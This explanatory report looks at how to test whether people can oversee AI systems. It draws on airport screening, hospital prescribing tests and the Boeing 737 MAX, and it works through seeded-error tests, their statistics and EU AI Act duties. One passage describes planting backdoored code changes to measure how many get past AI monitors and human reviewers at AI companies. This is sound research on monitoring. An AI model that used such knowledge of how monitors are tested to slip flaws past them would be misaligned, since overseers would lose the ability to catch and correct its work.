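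Covert tests can also reveal faults in equipment or procedures that retraining cannot fix, and the organisation in charge then has to act. The record of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is not encouraging. In June 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the TSA's new process for fixing weaknesses found in covert tests had not yet resolved any of them. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations criticised the TSA's own testing programme for a lack of independence. In March 2026 CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the TSA had not responded to a classified outside audit of its checkpoints after five months.

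### Aviation: pilots who test the training

Aircraft manufacturers design the flight deck, and airlines employ and train the pilots. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much training pilots need for a new aircraft model. It sets up a Flight Standardization Board, a group of FAA pilots and inspectors, to evaluate the aircraft and recommend minimum training for airlines.

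If the aircraft is a new version of an existing one, pilots qualified on the old version first fly the new one without extra training, so the board can compare how the two handle. Pilots then take the short course the manufacturer proposes and must pass a flight check. For an entirely new type, they take the full course. The board assigns one of five levels of training for the differences between versions. At level A, pilots only read about the changes. Level B adds instruction such as a computer course, and the higher levels require increasingly realistic training devices, up to a full simulator or the aircraft itself. If pilots do badly, the board can require a higher level or treat the aircraft as a separate type, for which pilots need a new qualification.

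It is hard to measure how well this works. Serious airline accidents are rare, but that is partly because of better aircraft, air traffic control and regular checks of pilots. No regulator would let some airlines train their pilots below the minimum for comparison. However, the best-known failure shows that such an evaluation can miss problems.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as a new version of an aircraft that thousands of pilots already flew. The FAA assigned it level B, so those pilots could qualify without a simulator session. The decision was valuable to Boeing, which had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

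Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly even when the nose was not too high. In its safety assessment, Boeing treated the pilots as the safeguard. It assumed they would recognise the unwanted movement and counteract it within seconds, using a procedure they already knew.

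Boeing did test this assumption with pilots in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the tests had reproduced only the movement of the aircraft, not the sensor failure that could cause it. In a real failure, the faulty reading would also make the control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The test pilots therefore faced only one of the several problems that airline pilots would have to diagnose at once. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had an earlier warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

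The training evaluation did not catch the problem either, because the evaluators did not know enough about MCAS. During development, Boeing extended the software to work at low speeds and gave it more power to move the nose. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training evaluators about this change. A jury later acquitted one of them, the only person charged. Neither the FAA's report on pilot training nor the manuals that airlines gave their pilots mentioned MCAS, so an airline could meet every training requirement and still have pilots who had never heard of it.

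Two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. The day before the first crash, a different crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, had dealt with the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely. So pilots could respond as Boeing had assumed, but not reliably enough for their response to be the main safeguard.

Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the US grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too far, and is weak enough for pilots to overpower. The FAA required simulator training for all MAX pilots. Before approving the new training, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tested it with airline crews from several countries with different levels of experience. A US law passed in December 2020 requires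 manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot.

### What would carry over to AI

Of the four tests, only threat image projection examines an organisation's own staff, on their own equipment, during their normal work:

| Test | Interface | People | Setting | When repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device validation | The manufacturer's final design | People similar to future users | Usually a simulation | After changes that create new risks |
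| Leapfrog test | The hospital's own system, with its own settings | A clinician enters the orders, but only the software's response counts | The live system, with invented patients | Usually every year |
| Threat image projection | The airport's own X-ray machines | The airport's own screeners | Normal shifts | Continuously |
| Aircraft training evaluation | The new aircraft or a simulator | Pilots selected for the evaluation | Simulators and test flights | After significant changes to the aircraft |

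In all four, someone other than the interface builder helps decide what counts as good enough, and the tests use situations where the right response is known in advance. A failure also has consequences, at least in principle, for an organisation or person who can do something about it. Tests of AI oversight could use these features with little change, along with Leapfrog's practices of varying the questions and including harmless control orders, which discourage people from rejecting everything. A further lesson from the 737 MAX is that a test should reproduce everything overseers would see in a real failure, including distracting alarms.

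Frequent updates are harder to deal with. An aircraft or infusion pump may stay much the same for years, but the supplier of an AI system may change it every month. Suppose an overseer checks 50 outputs a day and 3% of them, or 1.5 a day, contain seeded errors. Collecting the 214 seeded errors that an average screener needed for a reliable individual score would take about 143 working days, or almost seven months. By then the overseer would have worked with several versions of the system. An average for the whole team would be available much sooner, but it would not show who needed help.

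Some AI systems also change without an official update. Co and colleagues warn that AI prescribing tools may vary between hospitals even more than today's rule-based software, because the AI tools respond to differences in local data and can drift as those data change. They recommend giving such tools a test like Leapfrog's at least once a year, and perhaps more often.

Seeding errors in live work can be risky as well. An X-ray machine can remove the image of a fake gun as soon as the screener reacts, so the passenger loses only a few seconds. But a fake sepsis alert could take a nurse away from a patient who needs help, and a fake instruction to an AI agent could set off real actions unless the software intercepts them. Such tests might have to take place in a simulation, where people know somebody is watching.

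The hardest problem is that many AI outputs have no agreed right answer. People can agree on whether a bag contains a gun, but two experienced recruiters may disagree about whether a shortlist is fair, and two moderators about whether a joke is hateful. A tester could use only cases on which experts agree, but those are likely to be the easy ones. An overseer who caught every obvious mistake might still do badly on the doubtful cases.

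## How could oversight of an AI system be tested across two organisations?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) distinguishes two basic ways to test whether people can oversee an AI system. An auditor can use a checklist, asking, for instance, whether the overseers know they tend to trust the system too much, have had adequate training and have a stop button. Or researchers can run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period, and record whether they detect faulty outputs and override the right ones.

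A checklist takes little effort and is good for finding what is missing, such as a stop button, without an experiment. In Baltimore County, a checklist would have exposed the missing attendance logs for the gun-detection training. But the district could have ticked many of the other boxes, because its safety staff had a working cancel button. The sample checklist items do not cover whether a cancellation reaches everyone who saw the alert. Somebody could add that item now, but Langer and colleagues point out that such a list can grow forever, because there is always a more specific requirement to include.

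An experiment that sent a false alert to real principals on their own phones might well have revealed the problem. But it would have needed people who know how to design and interpret such studies, and its results might not have applied to another district. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. However, the answer to every question on a checklist can be a clear "yes" while overseers miss half the errors. It might be better to decide whether to run an experiment based on how much harm an undetected error could do.

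They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that it chose the best possible option. The vendor and the customer therefore need to agree on what they will measure, and what counts as good enough, before they see any results.

### From checklists to planted errors

Many of the tools are still checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns the Act's oversight requirements into checks, such as confirming that an operator can take control of the system at any time. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) provides a list for hiring software that includes the question of who is responsible for oversight, such as the developer or the recruiter. It would be useful for two organisations to answer this question separately, since each may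 name the other. Gaube and colleagues offer a more detailed template for documenting who monitors what and who can intervene. When they applied it to a hiring example, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other.

In a non-binding guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests a test that divides the work between the two organisations. The provider would build a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer would use it to see whether its own staff notice them, both before launch and as a training exercise. With an insulin pump, for example, the system might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor would have to recognise the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the correct one. AESIA does not specify how many errors to include, what score is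 good enough or how to count false alarms.

The seminar that produced Gaube and colleagues' definition of oversight also discussed how to measure it. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) reports proposals to measure the organisation's costs, the overseers' knowledge and mental load, and how well the supporting technology helps them detect problems. The participants also proposed comparing the AI system's performance with and without oversight to show how much the overseers contribute. They planned to develop a software toolkit to make oversight testable.

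Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed similar measures for AI companies, which increasingly use AI agents to do their research and other AI systems to monitor those agents. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate that people review less than 0.01% of the agents' activity. They propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and reporting the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo has already tested some of the monitors this way, but no company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. These companies both build the tools and employ the reviewers, so they could run such a test without negotiating with another organisation.

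European standards may settle some of the details. In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted measures to have key standards for the AI Act ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. A draft standard on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. It has a clause on testing for automation bias and others on overload, reaction times and oversight measures that the deployer implements. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It may therefore influence the provider's own tests more than it helps establish how well a particular customer's staff perform.

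### Running a joint test

In a *joint test*, the staffing organisation's own overseers use the actual interface under their normal working conditions. In an invented example, a benefits office (the deployer) uses software from a vendor (the provider) to process housing support claims. The software reads each claim and proposes a monthly payment, which a caseworker approves or changes.

The two organisations first agree which errors matter, such as refusing an eligible family, and which probably don't, such as a payment that is wrong by a few pence. They also need a pass mark, which is difficult to set because, as *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) puts it, there is no ground truth for "safe enough". But they can work backwards from the harm they are willing to accept. If the software makes 20 serious errors in every 1,000 claims and the office decides that no more than five should reach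 applicants, the caseworkers must catch 15 of the 20, or 75%. The limit of five is a judgement, and the office should be able to defend it to the people who claim benefits.

The next task is to build the seeded cases, preferably from real failures. The vendor has records of faults from testing and from other customers, and the office has records of successful appeals and past corrections. The cases should include missing information as well as wrong information, since omissions can be especially hard to spot. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked several AI systems to find them. Together the systems found 93, and all seven they missed were deletions. People may struggle to spot different errors, but a caseworker could also overlook a child the software left out of a claim.

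The mix of planted errors also affects the detection rate. Suppose caseworkers catch 90% of wrong incomes but only 30% of missing children. A test with equal numbers of each would give a detection rate of 60%. If missing children make up four-fifths of the software's real errors, the caseworkers would catch only 42% of errors in practice. Testers can correct for this by weighting each type of error by its real frequency, if the vendor and the office know it. Litvak did not know how the planted errors compared with those in real papers, and did not measure how often the systems criticised something that was correct. A joint test also needs plenty of cases without errors, to measure how often caseworkers object to correct output.

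The office then runs the test with its own caseworkers, chosen at random so that managers cannot send only their best. They work at their usual pace, with their usual interruptions. If they normally need a supervisor's signature to change a payment, the same rule applies in the test. The test would ideally include a busy day. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident at an AI company triggered 5,000 warnings and reviewers could examine only 50 a week, the backlog would take years to clear. Reviewers could probably work faster in an emergency, but a test on a quiet day would not show how much faster.

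### Measuring more than detection

According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers can monitor a system successfully only if they have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To correct an error, they must also be able to intervene, and a suitable intervention must be available. The table applies these conditions to 100 seeded errors at the benefits office, again with invented figures.

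| Stage | Errors still on course for correction | Possible reasons for losses |
|---|---|---|
| The screen gives access to the information that reveals the error | 94 | The interface leaves out a document |
| The caseworker notices it | 72 | A cluttered screen or too little time |
| The caseworker concludes that the payment is wrong | 62 | An unclear explanation or poor training |
| The caseworker changes the payment | 55 | An awkward override control or a lack of authority |
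| The correct payment goes out | 52 | Another system or colleague still uses the old figure |

The detection rate here is 55%, but only 52% of the errors end in a *completed intervention*, one that takes effect. The biggest loss occurs when caseworkers fail to notice information that was available to them. Neither organisation could tell what to fix from the 52% alone, but testers can separate the stages by combining activity logs with short interviews after the test.

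People who notice an error may not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts assessing teaching videos saw AI ratings that contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two. But they changed their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%). This does not prove that they failed to act, because keeping their own rating may have been the right response to a wrong AI output. In the benefits office, however, leaving the software's wrong proposal unchanged would send out the wrong payment.

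Tests should also measure response time, which Pistillo and colleagues divide into the time from an AI agent's action to a warning, from the warning to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. In an incident at OpenAI, the monitoring system raised a warning within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the agent took another two and a half hours. A test that stopped timing when the review began would have missed the longest delay.

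A higher detection rate can also be misleading if overseers have merely become more suspicious. Psychologists separate the two with *signal detection theory*, which compares the detection rate with the false alarm rate. They convert each rate into a position on a normal curve, called a *z-score*, and subtract one from the other:

*d′* = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

A higher *d′* means people are better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. Suppose caseworkers catch 55% of the errors and wrongly reject 5% of the sound proposals. Their *d′* is 0.13 − (−1.64), or about 1.77. If a redesign raises detection to 78% but also raises false alarms to 16%, *d′* is 0.77 − (−1.00), again about 1.77. The caseworkers are no better at recognising errors and reject more proposals of both kinds. Among 980 sound proposals, they would reject about 157 instead of 49. The office might still accept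 the redesign if errors do great harm and unnecessary changes are easy to reverse, but the vendor could not claim that the redesign had made errors easier to recognise.

The last step is to repeat the test when something important changes. Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often this should happen, and the question remains unsolved in the later version of their paper, *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering a new validation after changes to the model, its instructions, the interface or users' permissions. A joint test should also be repeated after important staffing changes, such as high turnover, a new training course or a higher daily target. The organisations need not repeat the whole test each time. If an update affects only how the software reads payslips, a short test with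 payslip errors and a sample of older errors could show whether a full test is necessary.

### Is it the screen or the staff?

A poor result does not by itself show which organisation should fix the problem. To find out, testers can vary the interface and the people separately. In the benefits example, the vendor has redesigned its screen, and the testers try both versions with the vendor's own test users and with the office's caseworkers:

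| | Vendor's test users | Office's caseworkers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old interface | 85% detected | 55% detected | 30 points |
| New interface | 88% detected | 78% detected | 10 points |
| Improvement | 3 points | 23 points | |

If the vendor had tested only with its own users, it would have measured an improvement of 3 points instead of the 23 points among caseworkers. It might then have decided that the redesign was not worth releasing. Perhaps the old screen hid an important document behind a second click that rested test users made but busy caseworkers skipped.

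The vendor's test would also have approved the old interface. If there were 20 serious errors per 1,000 claims, test users would let three through with that interface, within the office's limit of five. Even if every correction took effect, the caseworkers would let nine through with the old interface and about four with the new one.

The office's caseworkers did 30 points worse than the test users on the old interface, but the new screen removes two-thirds of that gap without any change in staff. If the office compared people only on the old interface, it could mistake the gap for a staffing problem and might spend its money on retraining.

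There is no single correct way to divide the 33-point difference (88% minus 55%) between the two organisations, because the interface's contribution depends on who is using it and in what conditions. Changing the interface first adds 23 points, leaving 10 for the staff and their working conditions. Changing the staff and conditions first adds 30 points, leaving 3 for the interface. The office can still use the table to decide what to change next, because it shows how much each option would add to the current result.

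The difference attributed to staff in this comparison could also have more than one cause. Caseworkers may know less about the software than test users do, or they may have more claims to process. To separate these explanations, some caseworkers could use the new interface with the test users' lighter workload. If their detection rate rose from 78% to 87%, workload would explain most of the remaining gap, and more training would probably achieve little.

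Evidence from hospitals supports testing both the interface and the organisation that supplies the people. *EMR usability and patient safety* analysed how 1,933 physicians rated their electronic record systems. Differences between systems accounted for 38% of the variation in ratings, differences between hospitals with the same system for 51%, and differences between individual physicians for 11%. The ratings reflect physicians' opinions of usability, not how many errors they caught. The differences between hospitals may also come partly from how each one configured its screens, not only from its staff.

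### How many seeded errors are enough?

A small test can give a very inaccurate result by luck. Each seeded error is either caught or missed, so the usual margin of error for a percentage applies. If the true detection rate is *p* and there are *n* independent observations, 95% of tests will give a result within about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of the true rate. To get a margin of *d*, the testers therefore need

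*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

observations. The margin is widest when *p* is 50%, so that is the cautious value to plan with. For a margin of 10 percentage points, the calculation is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 seeded errors.

This would be enough if 96 caseworkers each saw one error. In practice each person sees many, and their results are related because a careful caseworker tends to catch most errors and a careless one tends to miss them. Statisticians describe this with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. They then calculate the *design effect*, which tells them how many times more observations they need:

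design effect = 1 + (errors per person − 1) × correlation

If each caseworker sees 20 errors and the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. Multiplying 96 by 2.9 gives about 280 observations, or 14 caseworkers who each see 20 errors. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the testers should replace it with a figure from a pilot study if they can.

Testing each caseworker on more errors only slightly reduces the number of people needed. Doubling the errors from 20 to 40 each raises the design effect to 4.9, so the test needs about 470 observations, or 12 people instead of 14. It is usually better to test more people with fewer errors each. The cases should also vary between caseworkers, because if all 14 see the same 20 errors, the result may depend on whether those errors are easy.

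An office with only six caseworkers can test all of them, which removes the risk of picking an unusually good or bad sample. Testing each caseworker on 16 errors (96 in total) would then give a margin of about 10 percentage points for that team. The result would not show how their replacements will perform.

If the office gets the equivalent of 96 independent observations for each interface, a result of 55% for the old interface is compatible with a true rate between about 45% and 65%, so the old interface clearly fails the 75% standard. A result of 78% for the new interface is compatible with a true rate between about 70% and 86%. The new interface may meet the standard, but the office would need a larger test to be confident.

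Comparing two results takes more data than measuring one, because both are uncertain. With the same number of observations in each of the four groups, the improvement would be 23 points, give or take 13, for the caseworkers and 3 points, give or take 10, for the test users. The office could be fairly sure that the new screen helps its caseworkers, but the vendor could not tell whether it helps the test users. The vendor would need almost 1,000 independent observations per interface to distinguish a 3-point improvement from zero.

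Caseworkers who miss nothing in a test might still miss errors later, and the *rule of three* gives a rough upper limit on how often. If there are no misses in *n* independent observations, the true miss rate is probably below 3/*n*, because a rate of 3/*n* would produce no misses only about 5% of the time. The miss rate is therefore probably below about 5% after a perfect score on 60 errors, and below about 1% after a perfect score on 300. The 280 observations above count as only about 97 independent ones because of the design effect, so a perfect score on them would give a limit of roughly 3%.

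### Objections to testing people

People may be more careful when they know they are being tested. Pistillo and colleagues accept that tests with planted errors probably overstate how many real ones people would catch. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one, because overseers who miss errors during a test are unlikely to do better on an ordinary day. To judge how far to trust a good result, the office could tell its staff that planted errors will appear at some point in the next three months, without saying when, and compare the time they spend on each claim during the test with their usual time. If they normally take four minutes and the test average is seven, the test did not reproduce normal work.

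The rarity of real errors causes a similar problem. If one claim in 50 contains a serious error but one in five test claims does, the caseworkers will probably become more alert. Testing at a rate closer to the real one takes much longer. With one seeded error in every 20 claims, each caseworker has to process 400 claims to see 20 errors. At five minutes per claim, 14 caseworkers would need a total of about 467 hours. With one in five, they would need 117 hours, but they might catch a larger share of errors than they would in normal work. If an error is both extremely rare and disastrous, no practical test can show that people would almost always catch it. The vendor should then try to make the software block that error instead of relying on a person to notice it.

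Some cases have no agreed right answer. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that a system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, and even after the two organisations have agreed on one, they may disagree about individual cases. Several experts could judge each case independently, and the testers could report the disputed ones separately. On a disputed case, a caseworker would pass the test by recognising that it needs a second opinion, whatever the final decision. Some unfairness, as in hiring, appears only across many decisions. Testers could plant a known bias of this kind in a month of invented decisions and see whether the person who reviews the monthly figures finds it.

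A seeded error could also harm somebody if it escaped into real work, which is why AESIA would allow the forced error mode only in test environments. But a separate test takes staff away from their jobs. If the benefits office could mix 280 invented claims into its normal workload, the test would add about 23 hours of work instead of 467, since the other claims would be real. Mixing them in might be acceptable if the software prevented invented claims from triggering payments and revealed each one as soon as the caseworker had decided. American clinical laboratories already have to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients, and airport screeners see fake weapons among real bags.

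Vendors may not want to reveal their products' failures, which competitors could use against them. But an outside tester can run a joint test with a working interface and a set of faulty outputs, which it can keep confidential, and does not need the model's code or training data. The contract should specify what the tester may see and publish, because too much secrecy can make an assessment worthless. Pistillo and colleagues report that in the most extensive independent assessment so far of AI companies' internal use of AI, most of the decisive evidence was redacted. A planned check of how much computing power went to safety was also dropped partway through.

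A joint test can record which errors each person missed and how long they took, so staff have reason to worry that their employer will use the results against them. If managers could dismiss people for missing seeded errors, caseworkers might protect themselves by rejecting anything slightly unusual, which would raise the false alarm rate and spoil the test. Luck would also distort individual scores, as it does in moderators' audits. A caseworker who catches 78% of errors in the long run could easily score between 60% and 95% on a test with 20 errors. The office could give managers only the team's results and let each caseworker see their own. It should agree on these rules with staff or their representatives before the test, since people who distrust the test can easily undermine it.

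Cost is the hardest objection to answer. Langer, Lazar and Baum observe that small businesses often cannot afford a compliance department, and uncertainty about the rules may discourage them from using AI at all. The problem is worse for AI agents, whose actions can unfold in so many ways that comprehensive testing is too expensive for most deployers, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). A joint test can be much more limited because it only checks how people respond to a selection of known failures. Even so, a charity with three caseworkers is unlikely to design its own experiment.

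### Who should hold the test cases?

Whoever controls the test cases can influence the result, even without meaning to. If the vendor holds them, it may improve its interface for the specific errors they contain, for example by highlighting the fields where those errors occur. It would also have a reason to leave out failures that reflect badly on its product. If the office holds them, managers may prepare their staff for the test, and caseworkers who have taken it may tell colleagues what to look for.

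An independent tester could avoid most of these problems. The vendor and the office would both contribute real failures, and the tester would select from them, add cases of its own and retire each case after a few uses. The Leapfrog Group, for example, already sets the questions for its test of hospital prescribing software. Pistillo and colleagues likewise want independent or government assessors to check what AI companies report. The tester should not depend on the vendor for most of its income, or it may be tempted to set easy tests.

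Both organisations need the detailed results, including which errors the caseworkers missed and at what stage. The vendor cannot move a badly placed document if it learns only that the detection rate was 55%, and the office cannot improve its training without knowing which errors its staff failed to recognise. Other buyers would benefit from a published summary with the detection rate, the false alarm rate, the number of people tested and their working conditions. Working conditions are important because a vendor could otherwise advertise an 88% detection rate that it achieved with rested volunteers.

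### Cheaper designs

In a *silent trial*, an AI system runs on real cases at the place where it will be used, but the staff do not see its outputs. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one in Britain's National Health Service. Researchers reviewed the AI's results later, so a mistake could not affect a patient or influence a radiologist. Because the radiologists did not see the results, the trial could not show whether they would have caught the AI's mistakes.

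A silent trial can still reduce the work needed for a joint test. It shows how many alerts the system would produce at that site and how many would be wrong, so the employer can estimate the workload. Testers can also use the system's real errors at that site as seeded cases. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* suggests following a silent trial with tests of whether users understand the system and whether they tend to trust it too much, and then a limited pilot in which people approve its actions. Practice varies widely. A review led by researchers in Australia found a lack of clear guidelines for silent trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

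Organisations can also learn from records they already keep. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* treats clinicians' edits, overrides and acceptances as evidence about how they review AI outputs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record each defect in work done by AI, how serious it was, and whether someone found it during review or only later. This takes much less work than an experiment, but it counts only defects that somebody eventually finds. If reviewers catch 40 defects and 10 more come to light later, the detection rate appears to be 80%. If another 30 remain undiscovered, the true rate is 50%. Seeding a few errors would help to estimate how many defects remain undiscovered.

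Small deployers that use the same product could share a test site. The vendor would supply the interface, an independent organisation would run the test, and each deployer would send one or two caseworkers for an afternoon. This would spread the cost of preparing cases and analysing results. Because the caseworkers would be away from their usual desks and interruptions, the test would be better for finding faults in the interface than for measuring how a heavy workload affects error detection.

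Pooling results from normal workplaces could fill some of that gap. Suppose 20 small offices each have five caseworkers, and each caseworker receives five seeded errors. One office has only 25 observations, which gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, too wide to be useful. Together the offices have 500 observations, and the margin is about 5 points after allowing for the similarity of each person's results, or somewhat more if the offices differ a lot. If detection is poor everywhere, the interface is a likely cause. If it is poor in only a few offices, a local cause is more likely, though those offices would need more seeded errors to be sure.

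The vendor could learn even more by releasing a new interface to ten randomly chosen offices a month before the other ten. The difference between the two groups would show how much the redesign helps caseworkers in their normal jobs, without a laboratory study. The offices would have to record overrides in the same way and let an outside organisation combine their results, and the vendor would have to delay an improvement for half its customers.

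## Who is legally responsible, and should the division change?

A joint test can show why caseworkers at a benefits office miss the software's errors, but the law determines who must act on the findings. The EU AI Act, which has unusually detailed rules on this, gives providers and deployers separate oversight duties for *high-risk* systems. These include many systems used in hiring, education, policing and public benefits, and some AI in products such as medical devices. The European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk, as Laux and Ruschemeier note, so these duties will not cover most AI tools.

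### What the AI Act requires of each side

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A provider can build oversight measures into the system, such as a stop button, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second review of certain cases, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, reject or reverse a result, and stop the system safely.

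Article 13 requires the provider to describe these measures in the instructions for use. The instructions must also state how accurate the system is, which known circumstances could make it less accurate or create risks, and what maintenance it needs.

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. However, it remains free to organise its own resources when it puts the provider's oversight measures into practice. Suppose the instructions for benefits software limit each caseworker to 60 claims a day, and the office assigns 90. The provider could argue that the office is ignoring the instructions, while the office could reply that setting caseloads is part of organising its staff. The Act does not clearly settle which is right.

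Deployers must also monitor the system and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. If they have reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when they follow the instructions, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. They must immediately report serious incidents, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights law. But a caseworker who corrects a wrong payment has usually prevented an incident, so the correction may not trigger either of the last two duties. In the earlier example of a scanner fault spread over 40 hospitals, the vendor would still depend on routine feedback to notice the pattern.

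### What a provider may assume about the staff

Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. They must consider the knowledge, experience, education and training they can expect deployers to have, and the context in which deployers will presumably use the system. Where appropriate, they must also train deployers. A vendor that knows junior doctors will use its scan-reading tool at night should therefore not design it only for senior radiologists. But the vendor can rely on reasonable expectations, and the article does not require it to find out how each customer staffs the job.

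The article also limits the provider's risk management to risks it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If an office allows 30 seconds per claim, the provider may be able to make the screen quicker to read, but it isn't responsible for the understaffing.

None of Articles 9, 13, 14, 25 and 26 requires a joint test. Providers must test a high-risk system before they sell it, using measures and thresholds defined in advance. The tests must ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements, including the one on oversight. A provider probably could not show that people can oversee a system effectively without testing it with people, but those people could be volunteers who resemble future users. Providers may test in real-world conditions, which could involve a customer's own staff, but they don't have to. Article 26 does not require deployers to test their overseers.

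According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, some deployers must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system, and the assessment has to cover their human oversight measures. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A benefits office could comply by writing that a caseworker reviews every claim, without giving any evidence of how many errors the caseworkers catch.

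### When a customer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a customer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system, making that system high-risk. For example, an employer could become a provider by adapting a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a *substantial modification* as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A hospital therefore remains a deployer if it adjusts an alert threshold within a range the provider foresaw, but it might not if it reprogrammes the alerts so that nurses no longer see the reason for a warning. The definition covers only changes to the system, so a hospital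 that replaces experienced overseers with trainees stays a deployer, even though this could weaken oversight more than a software change would.

Amendments adopted in July 2026 strengthened the rights of customers that become providers. The original provider must tell them about known limitations and failure modes and give them technical access for testing, where they need this to comply with the Act. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. An ordinary deployer has no such right and must rely mainly on the instructions for use. A company that puts its own name on a hiring tool can demand more information about the tool's failures than a company that only uses it, although the recruiters at both companies need it equally.

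The Act's division of duties fits less well when a company builds its own system and pays another firm to supply the people who oversee it, as social media companies do. Suppose a bank develops software to assess loan applications and pays an outsourcing firm to review the results. The bank is both provider and deployer, because it built the system and uses it under its own authority. The outsourcing firm hires, trains and schedules the reviewers, but it may have no duties under Article 26. The bank would then have to ensure through its contract that the reviewers have enough training and time.

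### What changed in July 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet because the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and public services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

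Some systems may be exempt for longer. Before the amendments, the European Commission said that the high-risk rules would generally apply to systems already on the market only if someone significantly modified them, and that systems used by public authorities would have a later deadline. If the same principle applies to the new dates, an employer could buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the new oversight duties.

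The amendments also softened the duty of *AI literacy*, which applies to all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient skill and understanding. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The duty still covers people who operate AI on an organisation's behalf, which would include a contractor's staff.

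For high-risk systems, the softer wording may make little difference in the long run, because Article 26 will still require overseers to have the necessary competence and training. Until December 2027, however, the literacy duty is the Act's main rule on what overseers need to know. Before then, an employer whose recruiters don't understand a ranking tool could probably comply by offering them a course, even if few learnt much from it.

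The Commission can also limit some requirements for products that other EU safety laws already regulate to an equivalent or higher standard. According to Osborne Clarke's version of the amended Act, this power covers the provider's duties in Articles 9, 13 and 14 but not the deployer's in Article 26. A medical device manufacturer might then follow device law on oversight while the hospital followed the AI Act, which would make it harder to check that their duties fit together.

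### Standards and guidelines

European standards will set out the Act's general requirements in more detail. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Courts and authorities could therefore end up judging an interface largely by whether it meets the standard.

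In December 2025, AESIA described EN 18229-1 as a standard that would cover logging, transparency and human oversight together. Its current draft covers only logging, and human oversight has moved to a third part, EN 18229-3. The logging standard still matters for oversight because without records nobody can reconstruct what an overseer saw and did.

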